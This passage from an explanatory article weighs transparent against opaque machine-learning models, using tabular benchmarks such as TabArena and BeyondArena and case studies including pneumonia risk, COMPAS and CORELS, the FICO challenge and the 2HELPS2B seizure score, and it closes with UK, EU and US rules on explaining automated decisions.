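The proofs assume that the institution knows the true value of every type of applicant, so simplifying a rule discards correct information. In the terms of Dziugaite and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan count the approximation error and set the estimation error to zero. A college that learns from the results of past students has only noisy estimates. One extra question about essays would probably still help it, but 20 yes/no questions create more than a million types, most of which no past student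 belonged to. A complex rule fitted to such records can be less accurate or less equitable than a simple one, and the college may be unable to learn the better complex rule that the theorem guarantees exists.

This reply doesn't help an institution that already has an accurate complex model and simplifies it to make it readable. It also doesn't show that simple models fitted to noisy data are fair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan know that people choose simple models to avoid overfitting, and regard lost equity as a further drawback. However, their theorem covers trees and dropping inputs, and they leave open whether it extends to linear models, so it doesn't cover point scores that add up many inputs.

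In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and Benson (2022) searched for the best decision trees that kept the disparity between groups below a set limit. On new data, these trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models under the same limit.

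## Benchmarks on tables of data

Rudin claims that simple models usually match complex ones on noisy tables. Benchmarks test this better than a single example can, because they run many kinds of model on many data sets under the same rules and compare their errors on held-out records. Early results favoured simple models. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of potentially far more complex ones on the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. Hand concluded that simple models were often preferable because people could read them.

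### GAMs against commonly used models

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned each model extensively and used cross-validation throughout, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

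This conclusion rules out only a strict trade-off, in which a more readable model is always less accurate. A few data sets on which a GAM does as well as the opaque models are enough to refute that. Opaque models could still be slightly more accurate on average, or much more accurate on some problems. The study also predates the models that now perform best on tabular data.

### Transparent models against each other

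Billa and colleagues compared the accuracy of transparent models on 137 regression data sets, where the target is a number, and 79 classification data sets with a yes/no outcome. They tested nine regression methods and seven classification methods. Four methods, including the EBM, are in both groups, so there are twelve different methods in total.

The regression benchmark used R², the share of the target's variance that a model accounts for. The EBM had the best average rank, clearly ahead of a second group of symbolic regression, polynomial regression and IGANN, a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks. Linear models, trees and nearest neighbours came last. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression is less certain than the ranks suggest, because a test on the R² values themselves found no significant difference between the two.

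The classification benchmarks used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The EBM again had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent of each other within each class, did poorly. The other models' scores overlapped too much to rank them.

Billa and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict how much one method would outperform another from characteristics of the data set, such as its size, its balance of yes and no outcomes, and the overlap between its classes. This worked for most pairs of regression methods, but in classification the forest rarely did better than guessing the average difference. An analyst with a yes/no outcome therefore has little choice but to try several transparent models, as the XOR and majority-vote problems already suggested.

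The benchmark also measured what Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax," the extra training time for models built to be simple. Their program for optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long to train a tree as the ordinary greedy method. In these tests, the longer search produced trees with fewer nodes, which made them easier to read, but the greedy trees were slightly more accurate. The extra time is modest in absolute terms, since each final training run was limited to 300 seconds.

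Results like these depend on the settings. IGANN's developers reported that it could outperform the EBM, but they had allowed the EBM no pair terms. Billa and colleagues allowed up to two pair terms and found the EBM stronger.

The benchmark includes no opaque models, so it can't measure how much worse transparent models perform, if at all. If every transparent model does badly on a data set, an opaque model might do better, or the inputs might contain too little information about the outcome.

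### How a tabular foundation model makes predictions

For many years, the strongest opaque models on tables were gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost and LightGBM. They add up hundreds of trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Since 2025, tabular foundation models have overtaken them on standard benchmarks. These are transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, and their developers train them once on a very large number of tables. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe the steps for a model of this kind:

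1. A program draws a random graph of causes and effects. Each node gets a random function that computes its value from the values of its causes.
2. The program runs random values through the graph to produce an artificial table. Some nodes become the input columns and one becomes the target. If the inputs carry no usable signal about the target, the program discards the table and draws another.
3. The network receives the table with some of the target values hidden and predicts them. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. The schedule has 550,000 steps with 64 tables each, or about 35 million tables.
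4. To use the finished network, a lender enters its past loans with their outcomes, together with the new applicants. The network predicts the applicants' outcomes from the past loans, and its parameters stay the same.

In ordinary machine learning, the fourth step would train a model on the lender's data. Here it produces only predictions, so there is no tree or set of curves to inspect. Cheng and colleagues cite research which found that several of these networks make their final prediction by a simple comparison of similar rows. That resembles the nearest-neighbour method, but the network computes similarity from its internal representation of each row, which has no obvious meaning to a person.

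The networks also accept much larger tables than they once did. The first version of TabPFN, a widely used series, accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September 2026 version has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns.

### The TabArena leaderboard in October 2026

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public leaderboard that stays open to new models. Its organizers examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. The rejected data sets included duplicates, artificial data, very small data sets and images converted into tables. The organizers disclose that some of them also develop models on the leaderboard, including an earlier version of TabPFN.

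Cheng and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard as of October 2026, when it had 99 entries. In the table below, "default" means the model used its standard settings, and "tuned" means the organizers tried up to 200 other settings and averaged the predictions of the best combination. The foundation models ran with default settings.

| Model | Elo | Improvability, all data sets | Classification | Regression |
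|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1859 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1411 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM, tuned | 1254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| XGBoost, default | 1209 | 20.8% | 23.1% | 14.1% |
| Random forest, default | 1000 | 28.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% |
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

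Elo ratings come from chess. TabArena treats each data set as a match between two models, which the model with the lower error wins. The ratings are chosen so that the difference between two of them, D, predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning, or winning 91% of matches. The default random forest has a fixed score of 1000 points, which sets the scale.

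TabPFN-3.5 is rated 605 points above the tuned EBM. That gap implies odds of 10^(605/400), or about 32.5 to 1, so TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 97% of data sets, or 49 or 50 of the 51. This estimate comes from ratings fitted to all 99 entries, so the actual count may differ a little.

The EBM does much better against older opaque models. Tuned LightGBM should beat it on 71% of data sets, but the EBM should beat default XGBoost on 56% and the default random forest on 81%. Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion still looks reasonable for the models that most analysts were using in 2024, but the foundation models have made it harder to defend as a claim about the best available accuracy.

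### How much the winners win by

An Elo rating depends on which model wins each match, not on the margin. A model that beat the EBM's AUC by 0.0001 on every data set would win every match. A 97% win rate can therefore come from differences too small to matter.

Improvability, the other measure in the table, takes the margin into account. For one data set it is

(model's error − lowest error of any model) / model's error

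and TabArena averages it over the data sets. The error is 1 − AUC for yes/no outcomes. For outcomes with more than two classes it is log loss, and for regression it is the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size of error in the target's own units.

If each model had its average improvability on every data set, TabPFN-3.5's error would be about 14% lower than the EBM's, since (1 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.076) is about 0.86. Where the EBM had an AUC of 0.80, TabPFN-3.5 would have about 0.83. This estimate is rough, but it shows the size of the difference better than the 97% does.

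Improvability has drawbacks too. It is relative, so an AUC of 0.80 against a best of 0.84 gives the same 20% as 0.990 against 0.992. It also rises whenever a better model joins the benchmark. The tuned EBM's improvability rose from 14.4% in 2025 to 20.6% by October 2026, largely because the best models had improved.

The absolute errors are more informative. Erickson and colleagues published them for each data set, but only for models available by 2025, so the newest foundation models may do better than the "best opaque model" here. The EBM and linear models in this selection are tuned. The last column shows the EBM's improvability against the best opaque model shown.

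| Data set | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best opaque model | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit defaults | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1.5% |
| Job changes | AUC | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 | 2.0% |
| Fitness club | AUC | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.822 | 5.3% |
| Marketing campaign | AUC | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.919 | 13.8% |
| Food delivery time | RMSE, minutes | 8.27 | 7.41 | 7.37 | 0.6% |
| Toxicity to fish | RMSE | 0.950 | 0.898 | 0.859 | 4.3% |
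| Drug activity | RMSE | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.734 | 14.0% |
| Aerofoil noise | RMSE, decibels | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 44.5% |

On the credit data, with 150,000 borrowers, the best opaque model ranks two more pairs in every thousand correctly than the EBM. On the aerofoil data, the EBM's typical error is almost twice as large as the best model's. An Elo rating counts each of these results as one lost match. Improvability can exaggerate a gap, as it does on the marketing data, where the difference of 0.013 in AUC is about as large as the variation between random splits of the data. The EBM does better than the opaque models on some data sets. On one about identifying good customers, an EBM with default settings had an AUC of 0.751, and no opaque model exceeded 0.748.

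The pattern broadly fits Rudin's argument about noise. Whether a borrower defaults depends on many things that no record contains, and the EBM loses almost no accuracy on the credit data. The sound an aerofoil makes in a wind tunnel depends on a few physical quantities that interact, so a flexible model can keep gaining accuracy. The results for delivery times, which depend on traffic and other chance events, resemble those for the credit data, even though predicting delivery times is a regression problem. Eight data sets can't prove that noise is the cause, but they show that the accuracy lost by using a transparent model varies far more than an average suggests.

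### Regression and classification

Transparent models do worse on TabArena's regression problems than on its classification problems. In classification, the tuned EBM has an Elo of 1302, ahead of default XGBoost at 1225. In regression, the EBM falls behind, with 1150 to XGBoost's 1212. However, there are only 13 regression data sets, and the error bar on the EBM's regression rating extends 190 points downwards.

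The contrast is greater for linear models. In classification, their improvability is about the same as that of a default random forest, 32.1% against 31.4%. In regression it is 38.7% against 17.8%, and their Elo falls to 435. The scoring may be one reason. AUC, used for classification, depends only on the order of the predictions, so a straight line can do well if the risk keeps rising, even along a curve. RMSE, used for regression, penalizes the line for every departure from the curve.

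Billa and colleagues found a similar contrast in a comparison without opaque models. The methods differed clearly in regression but overlapped heavily in classification. The choice of model, whether transparent or opaque, seems to matter more when the target is a number.

The gap between the EBM and TabPFN-3.5 again shows that a higher win rate need not mean a larger reduction in error. TabPFN-3.5 leads by 995 points in regression and 544 in classification, which implies that it wins on 99.7% and 96% of data sets. The rough calculation from average improvability puts its error about 14% lower than the EBM's in both cases. TabPFN-3.5 wins more consistently in regression, but there is little sign that it wins by a larger relative margin.

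### Harder data in BeyondArena

TabArena splits its records into training and test sets at random, so both come from the same population and period. BeyondArena, a 2026 benchmark by Purucker and colleagues, adds harder cases. Some of its 142 data sets test a model on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, and others on records from a later period. It also has 27 data sets with more than 100,000 rows.

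Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena. It assigns 1000 points to default XGBoost, whereas TabArena assigns them to the default random forest, so the gaps between models can be compared across the two benchmarks but the ratings can't. TabPFN-3.5 leads tuned LightGBM by 449 points on TabArena, which implies that it wins on 93% of data sets, and by 227 points on BeyondArena, which implies 79%. Prior Labs acknowledges that tuned neural networks trained separately on each data set still do best on grouped, temporal and large data, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of the older models on the grouped and temporal data sets with up to 100,000 rows.

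Tuned linear models score slightly below default random forests on TabArena but slightly above them on BeyondArena, at 908 points against 873. This lead implies wins on 55% of data sets, and the error bars overlap. It comes entirely from classification, where linear models lead by 949 to 889, while in regression they trail by 793 to 830. Their average improvability is also worse, at 29.0% against 26.1%, so they win slightly more often but tend to lose by more. Linear models with default settings do worse than default random forests. The result is therefore modest evidence for linear models. Default random forests are also a weak opponent, since tuned LightGBM scores more than 240 points above the tuned linear models on the same benchmark.

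BeyondArena's leaderboard has no EBM. The benchmark that comes closest to real use therefore has no result for the strongest transparent model on TabArena.

### Equally accurate GAMs with contradictory curves

Benchmarks compare predictions, but people choose a GAM for its curves. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different methods of fitting a GAM can produce equally accurate models that differ from and even contradict each other, which is the Rashomon effect within a single class of transparent models.

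An invented example shows how it can happen. A lender records each borrower's age and length of credit history, both rescaled so that the average is 0. In its records the two are almost always equal, because people tend to open their first account at a similar age. Two GAMs predict the log-odds of default:

- Model A: −2 × age + 1 × history
- Model B: 1 × age − 2 × history

For a borrower with the value z on both inputs, each model gives −z. Their predictions, and so their AUCs, are practically the same. But the curve for age slopes down in model A, which makes older borrowers look safer, and slopes up in model B. A third model that gives each input a weight of −0.5 is just as accurate. An EBM's tiny steps would tend to produce something like this third model.

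The choice of model matters for a borrower who doesn't fit the pattern, such as an older immigrant with a new account. If her age is 1 and her history is −1, model A gives log-odds of −3, a 5% chance of default. Model B gives +3, or 95%, and the third model gives 50%. A benchmark can't show which model is right if its test records include hardly anyone like her.

Each set of curves correctly describes its own model, but no single set shows how age affects default. A lender that fits several GAMs and compares their curves will at least see where the data support more than one answer.

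### What benchmark scores leave out

Rudin and colleagues point out that in a benchmark, nobody cleans the data or revises the measure of success after seeing what a model has learned. In a real project, an analyst can find a problem in the first model, correct the records or add a better input, and fit the model again. Erickson and colleagues ran every model without adding new inputs, and they warn that adding them could raise accuracy and change the ranking. The XOR problem is an extreme case, because one new input solves it. Careful work on the inputs would help opaque models too, so the gap between transparent and opaque models could shrink or grow.

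The scores also don't measure how readable the models were. TabArena's EBM results come from averaging models fitted to different parts of the data, and the tuned entry also averages models with different settings. For regression, averaging several GAMs gives another GAM, whose curves are the averages of theirs, but for classification, averaging predicted probabilities generally gives a model whose log-odds are no longer a sum of curves. Someone who needs a single readable model might get slightly less accuracy than the leaderboard shows.

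Another gap in the benchmarks is how models handle changes after deployment. Erickson and colleagues kept 51 data sets but left out 68 that passed their other checks because they needed a split by time or group. Billa and colleagues did test transparent models under artificial shifts. In regression, they removed a quarter of the range of target values from training and tested the models on that quarter. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while trees and polynomial regression fell behind. In classification, they changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the rankings still overlapped. These tests didn't include opaque models, so they can't show whether transparent models cope better with change.

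Finally, benchmark scores don't measure whether a model helps people find errors in the data, and correcting an error can even lower the score. Suppose a lender's old software entered an income of zero for anyone whose loan was later repaid early. A GAM trained on these records would show a sharp drop in risk at zero income, and a loan officer would see from the curve that something was wrong. An opaque model would learn the same pattern without displaying it. If the test records came from the same software, removing the drop would lower the GAM's AUC, even though it would make predictions for new applicants with no income far more sensible.

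## Transparent models in medicine, courts and lending

In a real project, unlike on a benchmark, analysts can correct the data after reading a model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives this as one reason to use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. She had worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City from free-text repair tickets, inspection results and accounting records on cables, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed version of these data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models at the end were sparse, meaning they used few inputs.

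### Rudin's objections and her two proposals

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because a perfect match would make the opaque model unnecessary. Her other objections are practical, and several concern COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again.

Decision makers often have information that a model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the formula, they would see that it doesn't include the seriousness of the charge.

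Opaque models can also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If staff mistype 1% of answers, independently, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three answers, it would be about 3%. Many errors barely change the score, but Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. This is an objection to long forms more than to opacity, and it applies less when a computer collects the inputs automatically.

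Rudin also blames commercial incentives. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret formula, but it would struggle to sell three rules that fit on a card. The company also doesn't suffer when an error in its score keeps someone in prison.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent model performs equally well. A milder alternative would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. She accepts that too broad a ban could discourage companies from useful work. Rudin and colleagues also name tasks that probably don't need a transparent model, such as choosing advertisements or outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a person can check and correct the result.

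The ban would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to decide whether a gap as small as the EBM's 0.002 in AUC on TabArena's credit data counts as equal performance. A developer's failure to find a good transparent model also doesn't show that none exists, since each type of transparent model fails on different problems. The reporting rule requires only a number, but a company that hopes to sell an opaque model has little reason to tune the transparent model it is compared with.

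### Pneumonia risk and the asthma effect

*Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) describes a mid-1990s study that aimed to sort pneumonia patients by their risk of death. About 10% of pneumonia patients die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home with antibiotics. The team compared logistic regression, learned rules, nearest neighbours, neural networks and several other methods, and a neural network was the most accurate. However, one of the learned rules assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma.

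The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Because the neural network might have learned the same pattern, the team decided it was not safe to use on patients and used logistic regression instead.

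Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive treatment and 5% die with it, while 10% of other patients die. If nearly all the asthmatic patients in the records got the treatment, an accurate model would predict a risk of about 5% for them. If a hospital then decided they could safely stay at home, their risk would rise to 20%. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records got the treatment too.

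Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to pneumonia risk with a GAM that included terms for pairs of inputs. The data covered 14,199 patients, according to *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (2019), and having asthma again lowered the predicted risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) reports that such GAMs are competitive with random forests and neural networks on problems with a moderate number of meaningful inputs.

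Once someone has noticed the problem, they can repair the model in at least two ways. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests adding an input that records treatment and then retraining the model, after which the asthma term would probably raise the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents software for editing a GAM's curves, and demonstrates it by removing the asthma effect, so that having asthma no longer changes the prediction. This edit is cautious, since asthma may actually raise the risk. Like the correction to the lender's zero incomes, it would probably lower the model's measured accuracy while making the model safer to use.

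The asthma effect stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. A reader may accept a curve that treatment has distorted if it looks plausible. The GAM's curve for age also needs careful interpretation, and *Interpretability, Then What?* notes that finding the true effect of age would take further causal analysis.

The pneumonia work partly supports Rudin's view that accuracy and readability need not conflict. In the 1990s the team gave up some accuracy to get a model it could trust. Caruana and colleagues wrote that logistic regression, naive Bayes and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. A GAM with pair terms can narrow that gap, so the accuracy lost by choosing a transparent model depended on which ones analysts had available. The logistic regression is the only model that Caruana describes being used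 on patients.

### The CORELS rule list and the COMPAS score

CORELS is a program that finds optimal rule lists. Rudin reports that it took less than a minute to find this one for data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
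4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives, and of true and false negatives.

The comparison is strong evidence that courts don't need the 130 answers, but it is weak evidence about opaque machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, using surveys, rather than with a learning algorithm. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the formula if the company published it, so COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and probably not because it is complex. Other studies that Rudin cites are more relevant to complex models. They found that standard machine learning methods and transparent ones predicted reoffending about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

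A yes/no list also gives a judge less information than a risk score. It makes the same prediction for a 19-year-old man with no record and a 45-year-old man with ten past offences. Rudin presents a point score that separates people more finely. It adds or subtracts single points for age and past arrests. The totals range from −1, which means an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years of release, to 4, which means a 95.3% risk. A program called RiskSLIM chose the items and the points.

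Anyone reading the rule list can see and object to its prediction that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, even if he has never committed an offence, and his lawyer can challenge it in court. Another problem is that both the rule list and the point score predict arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

The COMPAS formula is secret, so whether it depends on race is in dispute. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race, age and criminal history as inputs. Race had an effect in that model, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model of it can mislead. If the score falls with age and then levels off, as the risk of reoffending does, a straight line for age won't fit it well. Where the age distribution differs between racial groups, the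 race term may partly correct for that error, so race would appear to matter even if the formula never used it. Rudin's group describes COMPAS's dependence on race as unclear and doesn't conclude that COMPAS is fair.

COMPAS was widely used for bail and parole decisions when Rudin wrote, and she offered the rule list as a potential replacement. She added that the evidence for simple models had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary ones.

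### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018, FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. The data covered about 10,000 loan applicants, each described by 23 inputs, such as the months since the latest late payment and the share of available credit in use. Rudin's team instead entered a transparent model made up of ten small additive models, each covering a topic such as length of credit history, and a final additive model that combined their results.

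| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (Rudin's team) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best opaque models | 73% (boosted trees) | 0.80 (neural network) |
| Six questions (IBM) | 71.8% | 0.62 |

IBM won first prize, and Rudin's team won a separate FICO Recognition Prize.

The additive model's lead of 0.8 points over the boosted trees is too small to show that it was better. Even if all 10,000 applicants had served as test cases, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. But the results do make a large loss of accuracy unlikely. Rudin's team supplied the figures for its own model, but the result on TabArena's credit data supports the same conclusion. IBM's entry shows that a transparent model can still be too simple. Its six questions classified nearly as many applicants correctly but were much worse at ranking them.

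One of the 23 inputs was an "external risk estimate", which, judging by its name, came from another scoring model. A simple model can do well when an earlier model has already summarized much of the relevant information. The borrower can see how much the estimate counted against her, but not how it was calculated.

The contest tested predictions on past loans, not how the model would perform if a bank used it to approve new ones.

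### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

2HELPS2B, a point score for patients in intensive care, has much more evidence of everyday use. A confused or comatose patient can have seizures that damage the brain without any outward sign. Hospitals detect them by recording the brain's electrical activity with continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which requires costly equipment and specialist staff. The score estimates a patient's risk of seizure, which helps doctors decide how long to continue the EEG.

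A patient gets 2 points for brief bursts of rhythmic discharges and 1 point for each of the following:

- a past seizure
- isolated epileptic discharges
- certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently
- a repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second
- sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern

In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) developed a seizure risk score from 5,427 EEG recordings of 4,772 patients at three hospitals. They used RiskSLIM, which searched for the best whole-number weights on at most six items. The score had an AUC of 0.819, and its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 2.7 percentage points on average. A penalized logistic regression under the same limits had a similar AUC (0.821), but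 its predicted risks were off by 8.9 points on average. Without the limits, logistic regression used 21 inputs and reached an AUC of 0.837, so keeping the score short enough to add up by hand lowered the AUC by 0.018.

Struck and colleagues compared the score only with other linear models, so an opaque model might have done even better. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), which describes RiskSLIM, likewise compares it with six ways of turning a logistic regression into a point score.

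A trained specialist also does much of the difficult work before anyone adds up the points, by examining the recording and deciding which patterns are present. The score can be simple because the specialist has already reduced hours of electrical signals to a few named findings. Its success doesn't show that a transparent model could predict seizures from the signals themselves.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.804, close to the original figure.

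| Points | Predicted risk | Observed, original patients | Observed, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |

The predictions were mostly accurate, but the predicted risk for a score of 2 was 7 percentage points too low in both groups. This makes little difference in practice, because the 2020 study recommends at least 24 hours of monitoring for a score of 2 or more, 12 hours for a score of 1, and one hour for a score of 0. Among patients who scored 0 in the first hour, about 3% had a seizure within 72 hours.

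In Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025), the neurologist Brandon Westover, who helped develop the score, estimates that at least 90% of hospitals with EEG services in intensive care use it. His figure does not come from a survey. The developers projected that nationwide use could let hospitals monitor nearly three times as many patients and save $54 million a year, according to Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*.

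Studies of hospitals that have introduced the score found smaller benefits. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added it to EEG reports at three Texas hospital campuses in January 2025 and compared monitoring times over the next four months with those in the two months before the change.

| Points | Average hours before | Average hours after | Recommended hours |
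|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues put the overall reduction at 22.5%, short of their 30% target. The averages in the table imply a reduction of about 15%, or 19% after allowing for the different mix of scores in the two periods. The study had no control group and was small, with only 14 patients scoring 0 in the period before the change and 16 in the period after it. None of the patients with 2 points or fewer had a seizure while on the monitor, but shorter monitoring gives staff less chance to detect a seizure without outward signs.

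Doctors could see the score and the recommended time, yet they monitored patients who scored 0 for 16 times as long as recommended. Some may have had good reasons, since most of the low-risk patients monitored for more than a day had suffered cardiac arrest, and their doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chance of recovery. A doctor who knows that the score predicts only seizures can take such other reasons into account, as Rudin hopes users of transparent models will.

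*Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* reports that monitoring times also fell in a before-and-after study of 235 patients. They fell at every level of risk, and the reduction was significant in the low-risk group. Duke Today describes a 2025 study at the University of North Carolina which found that the score made monitor use more efficient without making seizure prediction less accurate.

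In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried the score on a cheaper kind of recording, which usually lasts 20 to 30 minutes. They looked back at 670 of these recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. The share followed by a seizure within 24 hours rose from 12% at 1 point to 100% at 4 or more, though only five recordings scored that high. This suggests that the score may also help hospitals that can't afford continuous monitoring. Like the Texas study, this one tested whether the score was useful but didn't compare it with an opaque model.

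### What a list of successes can establish

One successful transparent model refutes the claim that high-stakes predictions always require an opaque one. The FICO contest provides the most direct counterexample, because its organizers had assumed that entrants would need an opaque model. But published successes alone can't show how often a transparent model will be good enough, because failures are less likely to be published. If researchers tried transparent models on 100 problems, matched the best opaque model on 30 and published only those results, a reader would see 30 successes and no failures.

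Rudin helped to develop the FICO entry, CORELS and 2HELPS2B, and she chose the examples in her article to support its argument. She writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her experience is relevant, but she may have chosen problems that suited her methods. She is also unusually skilled at building transparent models, and she acknowledges that many organizations have no analysts trained to build them. The accuracy of the best possible transparent model matters less to these organizations than the accuracy of one they can build themselves.

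The examples also all use inputs that people already understand, such as age, past arrests, late payments, asthma, and EEG patterns that specialists have defined and named. Success with such inputs is weak evidence that transparent models would work on raw images, sound or text. Even for tabular data, benchmarks are a better guide than these examples to how often transparent models match opaque ones, because benchmark organizers don't choose data sets because a transparent model does well on them.

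### Rules on opaque models and explanations

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organizations to use techniques that are as interpretable as possible when this suits the application. Its guidance in *Task 3* allows an opaque model if the organization has considered the model's risks and possible effects in advance and has the resources to design and use it responsibly. The organization also needs supplementary tools that explain the model well enough for the field and give the people affected meaningful information about the reasons for a decision. It should record why it chose an opaque model, and tell staff and the people affected that the tools don't give a full picture of it.

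The ICO's advice also depends on the type of data. For data about people's behaviour or social characteristics, it recommends prioritizing interpretable models and avoiding opaque ones, which would count against an opaque model of reoffending. It gives the same advice for unconventional data, such as readings from a phone's motion sensors, when they support decisions about individuals. The ICO is more open to complex models of biological or physical data for scientific research or for tasks such as steering a vehicle. It also accepts that the most effective systems for classifying images or recognizing speech are likely to be opaque. Where safety is at stake, it tells organizations to give heavy weight to accuracy, security and reliability.

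According to the ICO, lenders largely have to use fully transparent models because they must meet strict standards for justifying their decisions. Some banks and insurers also train opaque "challenger" models on the same data to test the transparent model's accuracy and find useful inputs for it, but the transparent model makes the decisions that affect customers. If staff who decide individual cases also see the challenger's results, the ICO expects the organization to explain both models to the same standard.

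This guidance is weaker than either of Rudin's proposals. Under it, organizations should consider transparent alternatives, but it does not ban an opaque model that performs no better than a transparent one, or require anyone to publish the comparison. The UK has changed the underlying law since Rudin wrote, passing the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The ICO reports that all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

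EU law also focuses on explanations. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rudin objects that when an organization has to explain such a decision, it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An organization can try to meet that duty by adding a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model.

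In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The Act doesn't require a transparent model, but such a model makes the reasons easier to find. The GAM in the earlier loan example added 0.6 to the applicant's log-odds of default for her debts and 0.5 for her late payment. A lender with an opaque model would have to estimate these contributions, and a wrong estimate might lead it to give her the wrong reason.

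Even with the GAM, the lender has to decide what to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant gets 0.4 for debt and 0.1 for late payments. She is then 0.2 above average on debt and 0.4 above average on late payments, so her late payment becomes the main reason for the refusal, although her debts added more to her score.

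## Image models built from prototypes and named concepts

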